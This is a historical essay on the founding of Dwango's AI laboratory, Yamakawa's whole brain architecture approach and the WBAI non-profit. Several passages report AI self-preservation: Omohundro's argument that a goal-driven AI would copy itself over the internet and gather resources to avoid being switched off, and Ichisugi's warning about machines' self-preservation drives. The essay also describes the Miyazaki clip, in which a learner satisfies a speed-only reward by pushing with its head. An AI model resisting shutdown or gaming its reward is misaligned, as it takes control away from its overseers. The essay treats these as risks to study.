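# The founding of the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 2014

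## Dwango, Yamakawa and the study group before the laboratory

Dwango, a Japanese internet and entertainment company, opened the Dwango Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Tokyo in November 2014. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who came from Fujitsu Laboratories, directed it until 2019. The laboratory worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including ones its designers did not foresee. Few organisations were attempting that in 2014, and Dwango, which earned its money from online video, mobile content and games, was an unlikely one to start. The founding also stands out for the laboratory's approach to AGI, which was to copy the overall layout of the brain.

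### Dwango, Niconico and the merger with Kadokawa

Nobuo Kawakami founded Dwango in 1997, when he was in his late twenties. According to a short biographical note (*略歴書*) from Kyoto University, he had earned an engineering degree there in 1991 and worked for some years at a firm named Software Japan. From 2006 he also worked on running the video site Niconico. The note, written some time after the laboratory opened, lists AI among the new businesses he was developing and describes him as an apprentice producer at the animation company Studio Ghibli.

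Dwango's video service Niconico was one of the largest in Japan. At the end of March 2014 it had 39.36 million registered members, 2.23 million of whom paid for premium accounts, according to the stock-exchange listing application that Kadokawa and Dwango filed on 1 September 2014 (*新規上場申請のための有価証券報告書*). Dwango also sold content for mobile phones, developed games and ran live events. Two subsidiaries, Dwango Mobile and the game developer Spike Chunsoft, each accounted for more than a tenth of group sales, with 13.3 billion yen and 4.1 billion yen respectively in the year to September 2013.

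Kadokawa published books, comics and magazines and made films and anime. It had been Dwango's business partner since October 2010, and the two companies formed a capital tie-up in May 2011. On 14 May 2014 both boards approved a plan to place the companies under a new holding company, Kadokawa Dwango. Shareholders agreed to it in June and July, and the holding company was established on 1 October 2014 with Kawakami as chairman and Tatsuo Sato, from Kadokawa, as president. Dwango's shareholders received one share in the new company for each share they held, and Kadokawa's received 1.168.

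Kadokawa and Dwango said they were merging so that Kadokawa's editors and back catalogue could supply content for Dwango's platforms, and advertising, online retail and overseas sales could grow along with them. AI was not among their stated reasons. The laboratory opened a month after the merger, but it belonged to Dwango, which survived as a wholly owned subsidiary, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the two were connected.

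### Yamakawa's career to 2014

Yamakawa studied physics before taking a doctorate in electronic engineering at the University of Tokyo in 1992. *Activity Report for 2019* (Shimizu, 2019) records that he joined Fujitsu Laboratories the same year and stayed until 2014. His thesis used neural networks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work best. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the links between many simple units.

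In a January 2017 lecture, *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The whole brain architecture approach"), Yamakawa said that combining reinforcement learning with deep learning (neural networks of many layers) had been his dream in the 1990s. In 1994 Fujitsu sent him to work on the Ministry of International Trade and Industry's Real World Computing project. In 1995 he and colleagues published work on "hourglass" networks, which pass their input through a narrow middle layer and so must learn their own compact description of it. He also tried stacking these networks. He said that he could not combine the parts into one learning system at the time, and that in the 2000s he could not do this kind of basic research at all.

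He returned to studying the brain through shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. From about 2007, he worked on a joint project with the Brain Science Institute of RIKEN, a national research institute, that used neuroscience experiments to study intuition, he said in *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか* ("When AI surpasses humanity, what will happen?"), a 2015 interview in Dentsu-ho, the advertising agency Dentsu's magazine. In the 2017 lecture, Yamakawa described the difference that interested him between professional players and programs. He said a professional grasps a position at a glance, which he linked to the frontal lobe and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain. A few promising moves then come to mind with the help of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, and the player looks ahead only along those. A program uses brute computing power to search widely and deeply,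 and evaluates what it finds.

By then shogi programs were beating professionals. In the Denō-sen series, five professionals played five programs in 2013 and again in 2014. The programs won three games, lost one and drew one in the first year, and won four and lost one in the second, according to *研究開発の俯瞰報告書* (2015), a survey of research fields by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). Shogi has roughly 10<sup>220</sup> possible games, compared with 10<sup>120</sup> for chess, and hand-written rules for judging positions had never worked well. Programs improved in the mid-2000s with Bonanza, which searched every legal move and learned to judge positions from records of past games. So machine learning could supply much of what looked like a master's feel for the board. But these programs could play only shogi, and JST cited programs able to play any game from its rules as an example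 of the newer interest in AGI.

Yamakawa turned to AGI in 2012, when he attended the fifth AGI conference, in Oxford, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel chaired. That visit prompted his AGI work in Japan, according to Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report of a Tokyo event at which he spoke. Japanese researchers began regular AGI meetings in July 2013, and Goertzel was a surprise guest at the second, according to the blog post *AGI Japan Meeting No 2* (2013). *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, 2014), a conference survey from when Yamakawa was still at Fujitsu Laboratories, defined AGI as AI built to acquire various skills rather than for a particular task. Yamakawa later emphasized solving problems "which were not assumed in the design phase" in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AGI* (2017).

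### The whole brain architecture approach

In the summer of 2013 Yamakawa began discussing with Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo whether a brain-like AI was feasible. They settled on the name "whole brain architecture". Yamakawa later stated its central hypothesis in two parts. The first is that the brain works by combining, in a fixed manner, machine learners that each have a well-defined function. The second is that engineers can build a general-purpose machine at least as capable as a human by combining artificial learners in the same way. The second part does not follow from the first, because it also requires artificial learners good enough to replace each of the brain's.

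A module, in this scheme, is a piece of software that bundles related functions, takes certain signals in and sends certain signals out, and in most cases learns from data. Developers match modules to brain regions by asking what each region seems to compute. The basal ganglia, for instance, appear to learn which actions bring reward, so a reinforcement-learning program takes their place. Ichisugi (2014), in *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The cerebral cortex and deep learning"), a set of slides for a seminar in January 2014, gave a provisional list:

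| Part of the brain | Candidate module |
|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex in general | Self-organising maps, independent component analysis, Bayesian networks (statistical methods that find structure in data) |
| Visual areas | Deep learning |
| Motor areas | Hierarchical reinforcement learning |
| Prefrontal cortex | State-transition machine (with a question mark) |
| Language areas | Chart parser, a program that analyses sentence structure (with a question mark) |
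| Basal ganglia, amygdala | Reinforcement learning |
| Cerebellum | Perceptron, liquid state machine (two types of neural network) |
| Hippocampus | Auto-associative network, which recalls a whole pattern from a fragment |

The question marks are Ichisugi's, and they sit beside the regions that have most to do with planning and language.

Learning modules can be combined in an enormous number of ways. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, treats the size of this design space as the main obstacle to AGI, since a mechanical search through it would need too much computation. The brain is one arrangement known to work, so developers who copy which of its regions send signals to which can confine their search to similar designs. At the 2015 Tokyo event that Dentsu-ho covered, Yamakawa also argued that a common architecture lets separate groups develop separate modules.

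Vision is an example of this matching. In the cortex, visual information passes through a chain of areas, from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal areas, that identifies what an object is. A deep image-recognition network is also a chain, and Ichisugi pointed out that in both, each later stage draws on more of the input and represents something more complex and more abstract. The network can therefore stand in for this chain of areas, taking in pixels and passing on a description of the object, which a memory module might store and a reinforcement-learning module might use to choose an action. The two are similar partly because Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, a forerunner of deep learning that read handwritten characters, drew on what neuroscientists then knew about the visual cortex.

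But the fit is far from complete. A second visual pathway deals with where things are, converting positions relative to the eye into positions relative to the body and then to the surroundings, which a network that only labels pictures does not do. Ichisugi also stressed that cortical areas differ markedly from one another, apparently because each has an innate structure suited to its own kind of information, whereas the deep networks of the time were much more uniform. His own attempt at a brain-like network, which had four layers and was built from conditional probabilities, read about 92% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 88% for a simple linear classifier and more than 99% for the best conventional network. He told his audience that just copying the brain would probably not give good performance.

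The idea looked feasible in 2013, and not ten years earlier, mostly because of progress in modeling the cortex. Researchers already had working models of the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, but nothing that learned its own representations of the world as the cortex does. Yamakawa called this the wall that deep learning had removed. The best-known evidence came from an annual contest in which programs label photographs from a thousand categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a deep-learning team brought it down to 16% while the runner-up stayed at 26%, and in 2013 it fell to 11%, by JST's account. Yamakawa also said that older AI could calculate and handle symbols like an adult but could not see and move like a small child, and that deep learning made the child's abilities possible. The contest results support one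 module of the scheme, but they don't show whether a dozen modules, once joined, would add up to general intelligence.

Whole brain architecture borrows the brain's wiring plan but lets engineers implement each part however they like. Ichisugi compared this to building a good aeroplane by taking hints from birds. Whole-brain simulation, which is easily confused with it, tries to reproduce the brain's physical processes, neuron by neuron if necessary, and counts as successful when the copy behaves like the original. Yamakawa objected that neuroscientists cannot yet observe the activity of a whole brain in enough detail, and that even complete recordings would not reveal which process serves which function.

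Yamakawa's view of how much detail to borrow from the brain changed over time. The optimism of 2013 and 2014 was based on a coarse model, and in 2017 he advised starting with the coarsest possible model and refining it where necessary. By 2021 he judged that a plan at the level of whole organs (cortex, hippocampus, basal ganglia) gave too little guidance to reproduce what the brain does, and he moved to populations of neurons of the same type. He also conceded that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few regions.

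### Ichisugi's 2014 paper

That optimism is clearest in a two-page paper for the 2014 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, Ichisugi (2014) argued that Japan's ageing population and limited resources called for machines able to do work that only people could do. He wrote that computational models of all the main organs of intelligence were available, though incomplete. The cortex carries out perception, planning, movement and language with a network of only about 50 areas, and the hypothesis that it is a Bayesian network was beginning to explain all these functions by a single principle. He described the basal ganglia as a general decision-making device, like a computer's processor, and the hippocampus as a general associative memory, like a computer's memory.

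Ichisugi argued that no undiscovered principle is needed to explain why brains are far more capable than computers, which already have processors and memory. He called the idea of such a principle a modern form of vitalism, the old belief that living things run on a special force. The successful models in computational neuroscience, he argued, are all ordinary information processing that a computer can reproduce. He attributed the brain's advantage to prior knowledge, meaning assumptions about the world that evolution has built in, some general and some specific to sight, hearing or movement, which make learning efficient. His argument against an undiscovered principle depends on the successful models being representative of the brain, but those that existed by 2014 covered the functions that were easiest to model, and the paper reports no experiment in which several of them work together.

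Ichisugi argued that an artificial brain would solve problems about as well as a human, but that its speed and memory would depend only on what its owner spent on hardware. It would also have no natural lifespan and could easily modify and copy itself, which he considered seriously dangerous. He wanted designers to keep any drive for self-preservation no stronger than necessary and to give commercial robots only the strength, learning ability and reasoning that their jobs required. Because highly intelligent robots could cause accidents or be deliberately misused, he considered them potentially hazardous objects and weapons, and he called for regulation of their development, manufacture and possession. He expected the technology to bring boundless wealth only if societies distributed it properly and solved their resource problems.

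### The study group and Kawakami's visit

Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Matsuo opened their discussions to the public at the end of 2013 as the Whole Brain Architecture Study Group. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the first open seminar was on 19 December. The group wanted to bring together people from AI, neuroscience and cognitive science, few of whom knew one another's fields. By Yamakawa's count, the sixteen meetings up to October 2016 drew about 200 people each.

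The second meeting, on 30 January 2014, opened at 6:10 p.m. with Ichisugi's talk on the cortex and deep learning. A professor from the University of Tsukuba followed with computational models of how the visual cortex separates a shape from its background, and Seiya Tokui of the software company Preferred Infrastructure spoke on the state of deep learning. Yamakawa, still at Fujitsu Laboratories, chaired a panel discussion on topics including how to test a model of the cortex and what deep learning could not yet do. Ichisugi also showed a draft roadmap from pattern recognition in 2013 to human-like intelligence, with an intermediate point marked "2020" and a question mark, and invited the audience to become pioneers of the field.

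Kawakami became interested in whole brain architecture when he attended the study group's third meeting. In a 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa said the laboratory originated with that visit. He also told the Future of Life Institute that Kawakami attended a seminar in 2014 and that an offer concerning the laboratory followed. The accounts agree, but both come from Yamakawa, and neither gives the date of the third meeting, its speakers or the terms of the offer. The meeting must have taken place after 30 January 2014, but it is unclear whether Kawakami heard about whole brain architecture before or after his board approved the merger with Kadokawa.

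## The opening in November 2014: aims and staff

Dwango opened the laboratory in November 2014, weeks after becoming a subsidiary of Kadokawa Dwango. The exact day and address are uncertain. Dwango had its head office in Ginza, in central Tokyo, but the laboratory may have been elsewhere. The company history in Dwango's annual report of 17 December 2014 runs to November of that year but does not mention the laboratory. Its last entries are the purchase of a company named Trista and the absorption of four subsidiaries. The report's plans for the video, mobile, games and live-event businesses do not mention AI either. Such histories consist mostly of mergers and share deals, but Dwango's does list the opening of a development office in Osaka in 2000, so the omission suggests that management did not regard the laboratory as a major step for the business.

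### Stated aims

In August 2015, nine months after the opening, Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that the laboratory was founded to help leave useful AI to the next generation. He expected AI to speed up science and technology, and said it could help with problems such as climate change and food supply. He did not mention AGI when he described this purpose. He described human-like AGI as the goal of his own research on whole brain architecture, and he was about to set up a non-profit organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), to promote it.

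By April 2017 he was putting AGI first. When the Future of Life Institute asked why the laboratory had invested in the field, he contrasted AGI with the single-purpose AI that already existed. The two answers are compatible, since a machine that speeds up science in general would probably have to be general itself. But he gave both well after the founding, so they don't show whether Dwango approved an AGI laboratory in 2014 or a broader one that Yamakawa then steered towards AGI. Kawakami's interest in whole brain architecture makes the former more likely.

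Dentsu-ho's *A→I Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records a panel discussion at which Yamakawa said that a general system would need to become better at analogy, using knowledge from one field in another, as people did when they watched birds and built aeroplanes. He also thought people should already be considering what to entrust to AI, because more than 99% of species have died out and he found it hard to imagine humanity lasting another 500,000 years in its present form.

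### Yamakawa's economic argument

In the 2015 interview, Yamakawa's economic case for AI research began with the fear that Japan would fall behind. Japanese engineers were good at writing robot-control programs by hand, but he argued that once robots learned control from data, those engineers would suddenly lose their lead and never catch up. He saw the same thing in image recognition. A company could once gain an advantage by refining a system for a single task, such as recognising faces, but deep learning had made it possible to recognise many kinds of objects, so specialising gave less of an advantage.

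Shogi supports only half of this, since learning from game records had made programs stronger without making them general. Jun'ichi Tsujii, who directed a new national AI research centre at AIST, argued in *AIRC at AIST and AI application in Patent Management* (2016) that general image recognition succeeded because ordinary people could cheaply label huge numbers of photographs using a ready-made list of everyday categories. In many other fields, only experts can label the data, and some have no agreed categories at all. A company with specialist knowledge should keep its advantage longer in those fields than Yamakawa's argument implies.

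The other part of Yamakawa's case was financial. He said that observers put Google's research budget at more than 1 trillion yen, and that advertising paid for it. Better AI made the advertisements more accurate, and Google reinvested the income in research. Japan had no internet company whose profits rose so directly with progress in AI.

This explains Google's spending well, but Dwango was one of the Japanese companies without such a cycle. In the year to September 2014, its video business brought in 18.5 billion yen of the group's 41.5 billion yen in sales, and depended heavily on premium memberships. Better recommendations or better-targeted advertising might have raised that income, but ordinary machine learning could supply both. By Yamakawa's figure, Google's research budget was at least 24 times Dwango's total sales, so Dwango could not compete on spending. A video company therefore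 had very little reason to pay for AGI research, even if the argument shows why Japan would want it.

Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University also saw the laboratory in national terms. At the Tokyo event in September 2015 that Dentsu-ho covered, he said that the United States, Europe and Japan invested in research in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, and that Japan was certain to lose if this continued. He named Dwango's laboratory among the efforts that might change the outcome.

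Dwango's own business suggests two other motives. Niconico streamed the Denō-sen shogi matches, and the five games of the 2014 series drew more than 2.13 million viewers in total, so the company already had an audience for AI. Yamakawa also wanted an open community of experts to develop AGI, an approach he compared to user-generated content, which is what Niconico's users uploaded. But both motives are guesses based on circumstantial evidence, and the founder's personal enthusiasm may have been reason enough to open the laboratory.

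### Kawakami's reasons

It is unclear what Kawakami hoped to gain from the laboratory in 2014. In December 2017, he gave up the chairmanship of Dwango but stayed on as a director and chief technology officer. He explained that he could do most for the company's value by concentrating on new technology, and that he would work on Niconico, AI and education (Hodgkins, 2017). So by then he saw AI as part of Dwango's commercial future, but this was three years after the founding, and it doesn't explain why he chose a laboratory for brain-like AGI over one that would improve Niconico's search or recommendations.

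There are some signs that Kawakami had a more personal interest. In a 2021 paper that also named Dwango as a funder, Yamakawa thanked him for discussions about research and development. Kawakami was also well placed to act on any such interest, as chairman of both Dwango and its new parent. Just before the merger, he was Dwango's largest shareholder, with 14% of the shares.

### How close AGI seemed

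In 2017 Yamakawa relied more on numbers to argue for feasibility than he and Ichisugi had in 2014. He told the Future of Life Institute that the human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains about 14 billion neurons, and that deep learning could partly explain about half of them. He said that image-recognition networks had in effect overtaken the visual cortex and temporal lobe, and that speech recognition had become very accurate. He said developers now had to combine models of several brain structures and reproduce some behaviour with them, and could then extend the method to the rest of the brain.

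The figure of half is less impressive than it sounds. A network can label pictures as well as a person without working the way the visual cortex does, and a count of neurons doesn't show how hard the remaining half will be.

Asked about the odds of human-level AGI within ten years, Yamakawa said it could come soon and that the average estimate among people involved in WBAI was 2030. At the 2015 event, Goertzel had cited median expert estimates of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though he expected a shorter gap between the two. Matsuda, who followed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had said 2029. People who join an organisation to build AGI are likely to be more hopeful than their field, so the WBAI average is better evidence of the mood around the laboratory than of expert opinion in 2017.

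Yamakawa expected progress to speed up sharply after that point, because a human-level AGI could work as an AI researcher and its owners could run great numbers of them around the clock. In 2015 he had said that he hoped for a "soft" transition lasting years or more than a decade, so gradual that people would notice it only once it was over. He hoped that more people would then live without work and that nobody would be less happy.

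### Yamakawa on the risks

Yamakawa discussed the dangers of advanced AI at length in the 2015 interview. He considered an argument by the American researcher Stephen Omohundro especially important. According to this argument, a machine given the single goal of winning at chess would have a reason to copy itself to other computers over the internet, because it cannot gather more knowledge once someone switches it off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win. As more of these means become goals, hostility towards people could appear among them, although nobody intended it.

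His answer followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had called for work on designing an AI's values and on containing it safely. Yamakawa thought that researchers from many disciplines should work out how to control AI before it surpassed humans, and that doing so could make this kind of risk small enough. He was less persuaded by Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who had predicted a world war between people who wanted to make way for superintelligent machines and people who put humanity's survival first. Yamakawa found the forecast's assumption that superintelligence was bound to destroy humanity unrealistic, but he said that even a small chance of this should not be ignored because the damage would be so great.

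He wanted advanced AI to have two supreme goals, everyone's happiness and humanity's survival, and to find the balance between them. He reasoned that people might get on better and be happier if they were all alike, but that uniform populations die out easily. Survival requires diversity, and acting differently from everyone else is not always comfortable. Omohundro's argument applies to this design as well, because a machine cannot keep humanity happy and alive after someone has switched it off, so it too has a reason to copy itself and gather resources. Somebody would also have to decide how much happiness to give up for how much survival, and leaving that to the machine would give it the most important choice.

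By 2017 Yamakawa called the society he hoped for an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", made up of augmented humans and public AIs. He said that no human could fully understand it, but that humans could control its basic direction. It is hard to see how they would know whether they were succeeding. He also said, as a very personal view, that intelligence deserved to survive, and that in some futures its survival might come to matter more than that of the human race.

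He also worried about misuse. In 2015 he compared AI to nuclear technology and biotechnology. In 2017 he contrasted people in a large field with only bamboo spears, who can hardly wipe each other out, with people in a small room with bombs, where any one of them can kill everyone. Ten people might watch and trust one another, he argued, but ten billion could not. He thought weapons would inevitably outpace defences at times, and that widening inequality could provoke wars. He did not think it was too early for safety research, and he wanted several methods of calculating the existential risk from AGI.

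He said in 2017 that copying the brain's architecture, the laboratory's approach, would make it easier to build AI with human behaviour and values, and that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with such an AI even if it became superintelligent. The argument has some merit, because whole brain architecture builds a system from parts with known functions, so developers have some idea of where to look when the system misbehaves.

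But the claim assumes that the brain's layout gives people their values. Engineers still choose the contents of each module, and a reinforcement-learning module will pursue whatever they reward. People share a brain layout and still disagree strongly about values. Not all human motives are reassuring, either. Humans have a strong drive for self-preservation, and Ichisugi, who spoke on the risks and safety of human-like AI at the 2015 event that Dentsu-ho covered, had warned in 2014 against giving machines more of that drive than they needed.

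The claim also depends on the likeness lasting. Yamakawa had said in 2015 that once AI began to design its own successors, they might not keep resembling the brain. Superintelligent systems, with which easy communication would matter most, are therefore the least likely to be brain-like. At the 2016 panel he added that an AI without a mind could still have an interface that expressed emotions and seemed human. If he was right, a pleasant conversation with a machine is poor evidence that it shares anyone's values.

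### Staff and money

Yamakawa was the director, and by September 2015 Ichisugi and Matsuo, the study group's other two founders, were visiting researchers. Dentsu-ho names nobody else at the laboratory. Ichisugi and Matsuo kept their posts at AIST and the University of Tokyo. In 2015 Yamakawa also became head of WBAI, a visiting researcher at AIST's new centre and a visiting professor at the University of Electro-Communications.

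A year after it opened, the laboratory mainly promoted AGI research and served as a hub for researchers in the field. Its staffing suited that role, since visiting researchers with jobs elsewhere can link institutions more easily than they can carry out a long engineering project. Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics were among the main founders of an AGI interest group within the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The group held its first symposium in September 2015.

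The laboratory's budget and headcount are unknown. The Future of Life Institute's interviewers spoke of a "large investment", but Yamakawa gave no figure in his answer. Kadokawa Dwango's first annual report lists 174 million yen of research and development for the whole group between October 2014 and March 2015, mainly for packaged games, against sales of 100.6 billion yen. If that total included the laboratory, the laboratory cost less than half of it, or 87 million yen, in its first five months. But the group must have booked much of its technical work under other headings. In the previous year, Dwango had reported only 2 million yen of research and development for its video business, while investing 1.4 billion yen in servers and other equipment for it. The laboratory's costs may also have been recorded elsewhere.

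AIST opened its Artificial Intelligence Research Center in May 2015, six months after Dwango's laboratory opened, with 33 researchers and 77 people in all. Tsujii called that a small start. By September 2016 the centre had 348 people, including more than 60 from universities and 17 from companies. Tsujii put solving practical problems with industry ahead of research for its own sake. He thought Japanese universities, which encouraged deep work on single topics, made it hard for specialists in different fields to collaborate closely, so he gathered them in one centre. Yamakawa's laboratory dealt with the same problem by connecting people who stayed where they were, including Ichisugi, who worked on brain-inspired AI at Tsujii's centre.

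## The laboratory inside Dwango, 2015 to 2019

### A company laboratory and a non-profit

WBAI opened in August 2015, nine months after the laboratory, and Yamakawa headed both. In his interview with Yuzo Ono for Dentsu-ho, he said he wanted WBAI to promote brain-like AGI over the long term and in the public interest, build a community of researchers from several fields, and do some basic research itself. He also expected it to release technical information so that specialists in ethics and economics could debate the technology with its developers. Such promises would have been less credible from a subsidiary of a listed company, because its owners could change its purpose or close it.

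WBAI had its office in the laboratory, so in practice the two were not very separate. The laboratory's staff wrote software, while WBAI ran seminars and looked for collaborators, first in Japan and then abroad when it could not find enough researchers at home. WBAI held its first hackathon, a contest in which teams build software in a short time, in September 2015. The student winners attended a conference on brain-inspired AI in Lyon that November.

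Yamakawa also took on more posts outside Dwango. Shimizu lists a fellowship at Keio University from 2016, visiting positions at the University of Tokyo's medical school and RIKEN, and two years as editor-in-chief for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In 2017 WBAI helped translate the Asilomar AI Principles, the Future of Life Institute's guidelines on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. In a notice quoted on the bookmarking site Hatena, WBAI said the principles had strongly influenced its philosophy.

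### Life in Silico

The laboratory's best-documented software is Life in Silico (LIS), a simulated world for training agents. In *A Game-Engine-Based Learning Environment Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), Nakamura and Yamakawa argued that a machine meant for many kinds of tasks has to learn in varied and realistic surroundings. Game engines, the programs that run video games, had become cheap enough to provide such surroundings.

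In LIS, the game engine Unity ran the world and captured images from the agent's camera, while a separate Python program did the learning. The two exchanged messages over a network connection. After each action, the learner received a new image and sometimes a reward. According to the laboratory's documentation, the sample scene took about six hours on a machine with a graphics processor. Users could speed up simulated time or put several agents in one world.

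The documentation cites a paper on the network that won the 2012 photograph-labelling contest and another on DeepMind's 2015 system, which learned to play Atari games from the screen. LIS also loaded a ready-made image-recognition model when it started. So the sample agent apparently used one network to interpret the picture and a reinforcement learner to choose the action. That would cover two rows of Ichisugi's 2014 table, the visual areas and the basal ganglia, which is far short of a whole brain.

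The laboratory released the code under an open licence and, in the documentation, invited users to send their agents to Masayoshi Nakamura, at a Dwango address, for a showcase. Nakamura and Yamakawa hoped that people without expert training would take up AGI research as a hobby, and wrote of a "Democratization of AGI". About 150 people took part in a hackathon on LIS that the laboratory held in April 2016. At least one programmer was still working through the code in 2019, and wrote *LIS (Life in Silico) のソースを読んでみる* ("Reading the LIS source") about it.

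### WBAI changes its plans

The hackathon's success was one of three things that changed WBAI's plans in 2016. Another was the start of OpenAI in December 2015. During that year, people from WBAI and the Japanese AGI interest group had talked with researchers abroad about founding a non-profit as a counterweight to companies such as Google. OpenAI had much the same purpose, and the talks seem to have ended when it started.

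DeepMind was the third. WBAI had planned for the long term, but DeepMind was advancing quickly by combining deep learning with reinforcement learning, and it also took ideas from the brain. Some people around WBAI worried that DeepMind would reach AGI first by a roughly similar route. One scenario put the date at 2018, which was far too early.

WBAI therefore turned to hobbyist engineers, which made sense because it could attract 150 volunteers more easily than a few full-time neuroscientists. In July 2016 it held another hackathon, on networks that learn by predicting their next input, and it set up a community for developers. Popularising new techniques became a larger part of its work.

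But LIS did not solve WBAI's main problem, which was that it still lacked a basic diagram of the brain's connections for developers to follow. Without one, its volunteers had modules to train but no plan for joining them. LIS also lost some of its value during 2016, as Google, OpenAI and the Czech company GoodAI released their own training environments. WBAI needed people just to evaluate these.

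### The Miyazaki demonstration

The laboratory became known to a much wider public through a short scene in a documentary about the Studio Ghibli director Hayao Miyazaki, which the broadcaster NHK showed on 13 November 2016. Miyazaki was then 75 and working on a short computer-animated film about a caterpillar. In the scene, Kawakami, who was also an apprentice producer at Ghibli, showed an animation to Miyazaki and the producer Toshio Suzuki.

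The animation's humanoid figures twisted along the ground, pushing themselves forward with their heads. The Tokyo Reporter's *Hayao Miyazaki blasts animators on NHK over AI-generated 'zombie' clip* quotes Kawakami as explaining that this resulted from teaching the program to "move faster". The program did not account for pain or the importance of the head, so it used the head like a foot.

Neither press report of the scene names the learning method, but LIS used reinforcement learning, and the result is typical of it. If the reward depends only on speed, a program can learn to push with the head as it would with a limb. People protect their heads because injury hurts and can kill them, but the goal didn't account for pain or death. The chess machine that had worried Yamakawa in 2015 was a far more dangerous example of the same problem.

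Kawakami suggested that the movement might suit a zombie game, and that AI could find disturbing movements that people would never think of. Miyazaki answered that the movement reminded him of a friend whose disability made even a high-five difficult. He said that he could not find the clip interesting and that the people who made it had probably given no thought to pain. He added that they were free to make disturbing things, but he did not want to connect this to Ghibli's work and felt it was an insult to life. Kawakami replied that it was only an experiment and not meant for release. Miyazaki said he understood that.

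Kawakami and Miyazaki agreed that pain played no part in the program. Kawakami saw this as a source of new ideas, but Miyazaki thought it made the result worthless, because he expected an animator to feel something for the body being drawn. Calling the clip an experiment therefore did not answer his objection. Some viewers agreed with Miyazaki, while others accused him of prejudice for comparing his friend to a zombie-like figure.

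Suzuki then asked the team what they hoped to achieve, and one member said they wanted to build a machine that could draw pictures like a person. The film then cut to Miyazaki at his drawing board, saying he felt the end of the world was near because people were losing confidence. He may not have been responding to the team's goal, although the cut makes it look that way.

Press reports disagree about Kawakami's role. Loveridge calls him Dwango's president in *Hayao Miyazaki Calls AI CG Animation Presentation 'An Insult to Life Itself'*, while the Tokyo Reporter calls him the laboratory's chairman. According to the group's annual report for the year to March 2019, he had been chairman of Dwango since 2000 and president of its parent company since June 2015. Yamakawa ran the laboratory throughout, and the Future of Life Institute still introduced him as the laboratory's director in October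 2017. Both press reports credit the animation to a computer-graphics team at the laboratory, but neither names the team's members or mentions Yamakawa, so his part in the work is unknown.

The scene returned to the news in March 2025, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and users shared many pictures in Ghibli's style on social media. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* described the remark as a judgement on artificial intelligence. That description is too broad, since Miyazaki was reacting to one clip, from software that controlled a figure's movements and did not draw pictures, though he also said that he would never want to use the technology in his work. The comparison with ChatGPT fits the team member's answer to Suzuki better than the clip.

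### Dwango's other AI work

By August 2018 Dwango also had a machine-learning department, Dwango Media Village. That month it took a system for animating imaginary creatures to the SIGGRAPH computer-graphics conference in Vancouver. In its announcement, Dwango (2018) traced this research to LIS and the hackathon, so some of the laboratory's work had moved into the new department, or at least influenced it.

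The system divided learning between two parts. A "Motion-Maker" used a fairly simple search to work out how each creature could move its body, and a "Decision-Maker" chose between broader actions such as eating and swarming. This reduced the computation enough for tens of creatures to learn in real time on a mobile device, whereas such a simulation would normally need a powerful server. Visitors to the stand could mix creatures together and watch the offspring learn to move. Dwango said that some of the movements defied conventional human wisdom and might give ideas to animators and game designers. Kawakami had told Miyazaki much the same, but these invented creatures were unlikely to remind anyone of a disabled friend.

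In December 2018 Dwango released ARTILIFE, an app for observing and raising artificial life. The group's annual report does not name its developer, but the app seems to be the closest this line of research came to a commercial product.

Other projects were closer to Niconico's business. Dwango Media Village lists a system that converts a speaker's voice into any of 100 others, a tool that recommends thumbnail images from a video's tags and the density of its comments, and reinforcement learning for games that users had posted. The department continued after the laboratory closed, since its list includes a conference visit in 2020.

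The name of a scholarship suggests that Dwango also paid for AI education. The University of Tokyo's *Research and Education*, a web page about its AI work, lists a "Toyota / Dwango Advanced AI Scholarship" but gives no amount and mentions no connection with the laboratory.

Hardly any of this appears in the group's accounts. In its annual report for the year to March 2019, the group reported research and development spending of 171 million yen for the whole group, slightly less than it had reported for its first six months. The report's research section mentions neither the laboratory nor Media Village, although Media Village certainly existed by then, so the group must have recorded at least some of its AI spending elsewhere.

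### Kawakami steps back and the laboratory closes

Nobuo Kawakami, who had backed the laboratory, gradually gave up his senior posts. He stepped down as Dwango's chairman in December 2017 but remained president of the whole group, as Hodgkins reported in *Dwango Chairman Nobuo Kawakami Steps Down* (2017). His influence over the laboratory probably changed little. A bigger change came in February 2019, when he stepped down as group president and stayed on only as a director, though he was still the largest shareholder, with 8.8% of the shares. Masaki Matsubara, who had run the publisher Kadokawa, took over the group, and Takeshi Natsuno became president of Dwango.

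The group was about to report a net loss of 4.1 billion yen for the year to March 2019, after a profit of 1.0 billion the year before. Its publishing, film and games businesses were doing well. The loss came mainly from write-downs of 4.2 billion yen on fixed assets at Dwango and other subsidiaries. The web business, nearly all of it Dwango's, more than doubled its operating loss to 2.6 billion yen. Niconico's paying members had fallen by about a fifth in five years, to 1.8 million. Dwango's location-based mobile game Tekuteku Tekuteku, launched in November 2018, earned so little that the company decided to end it the following June.

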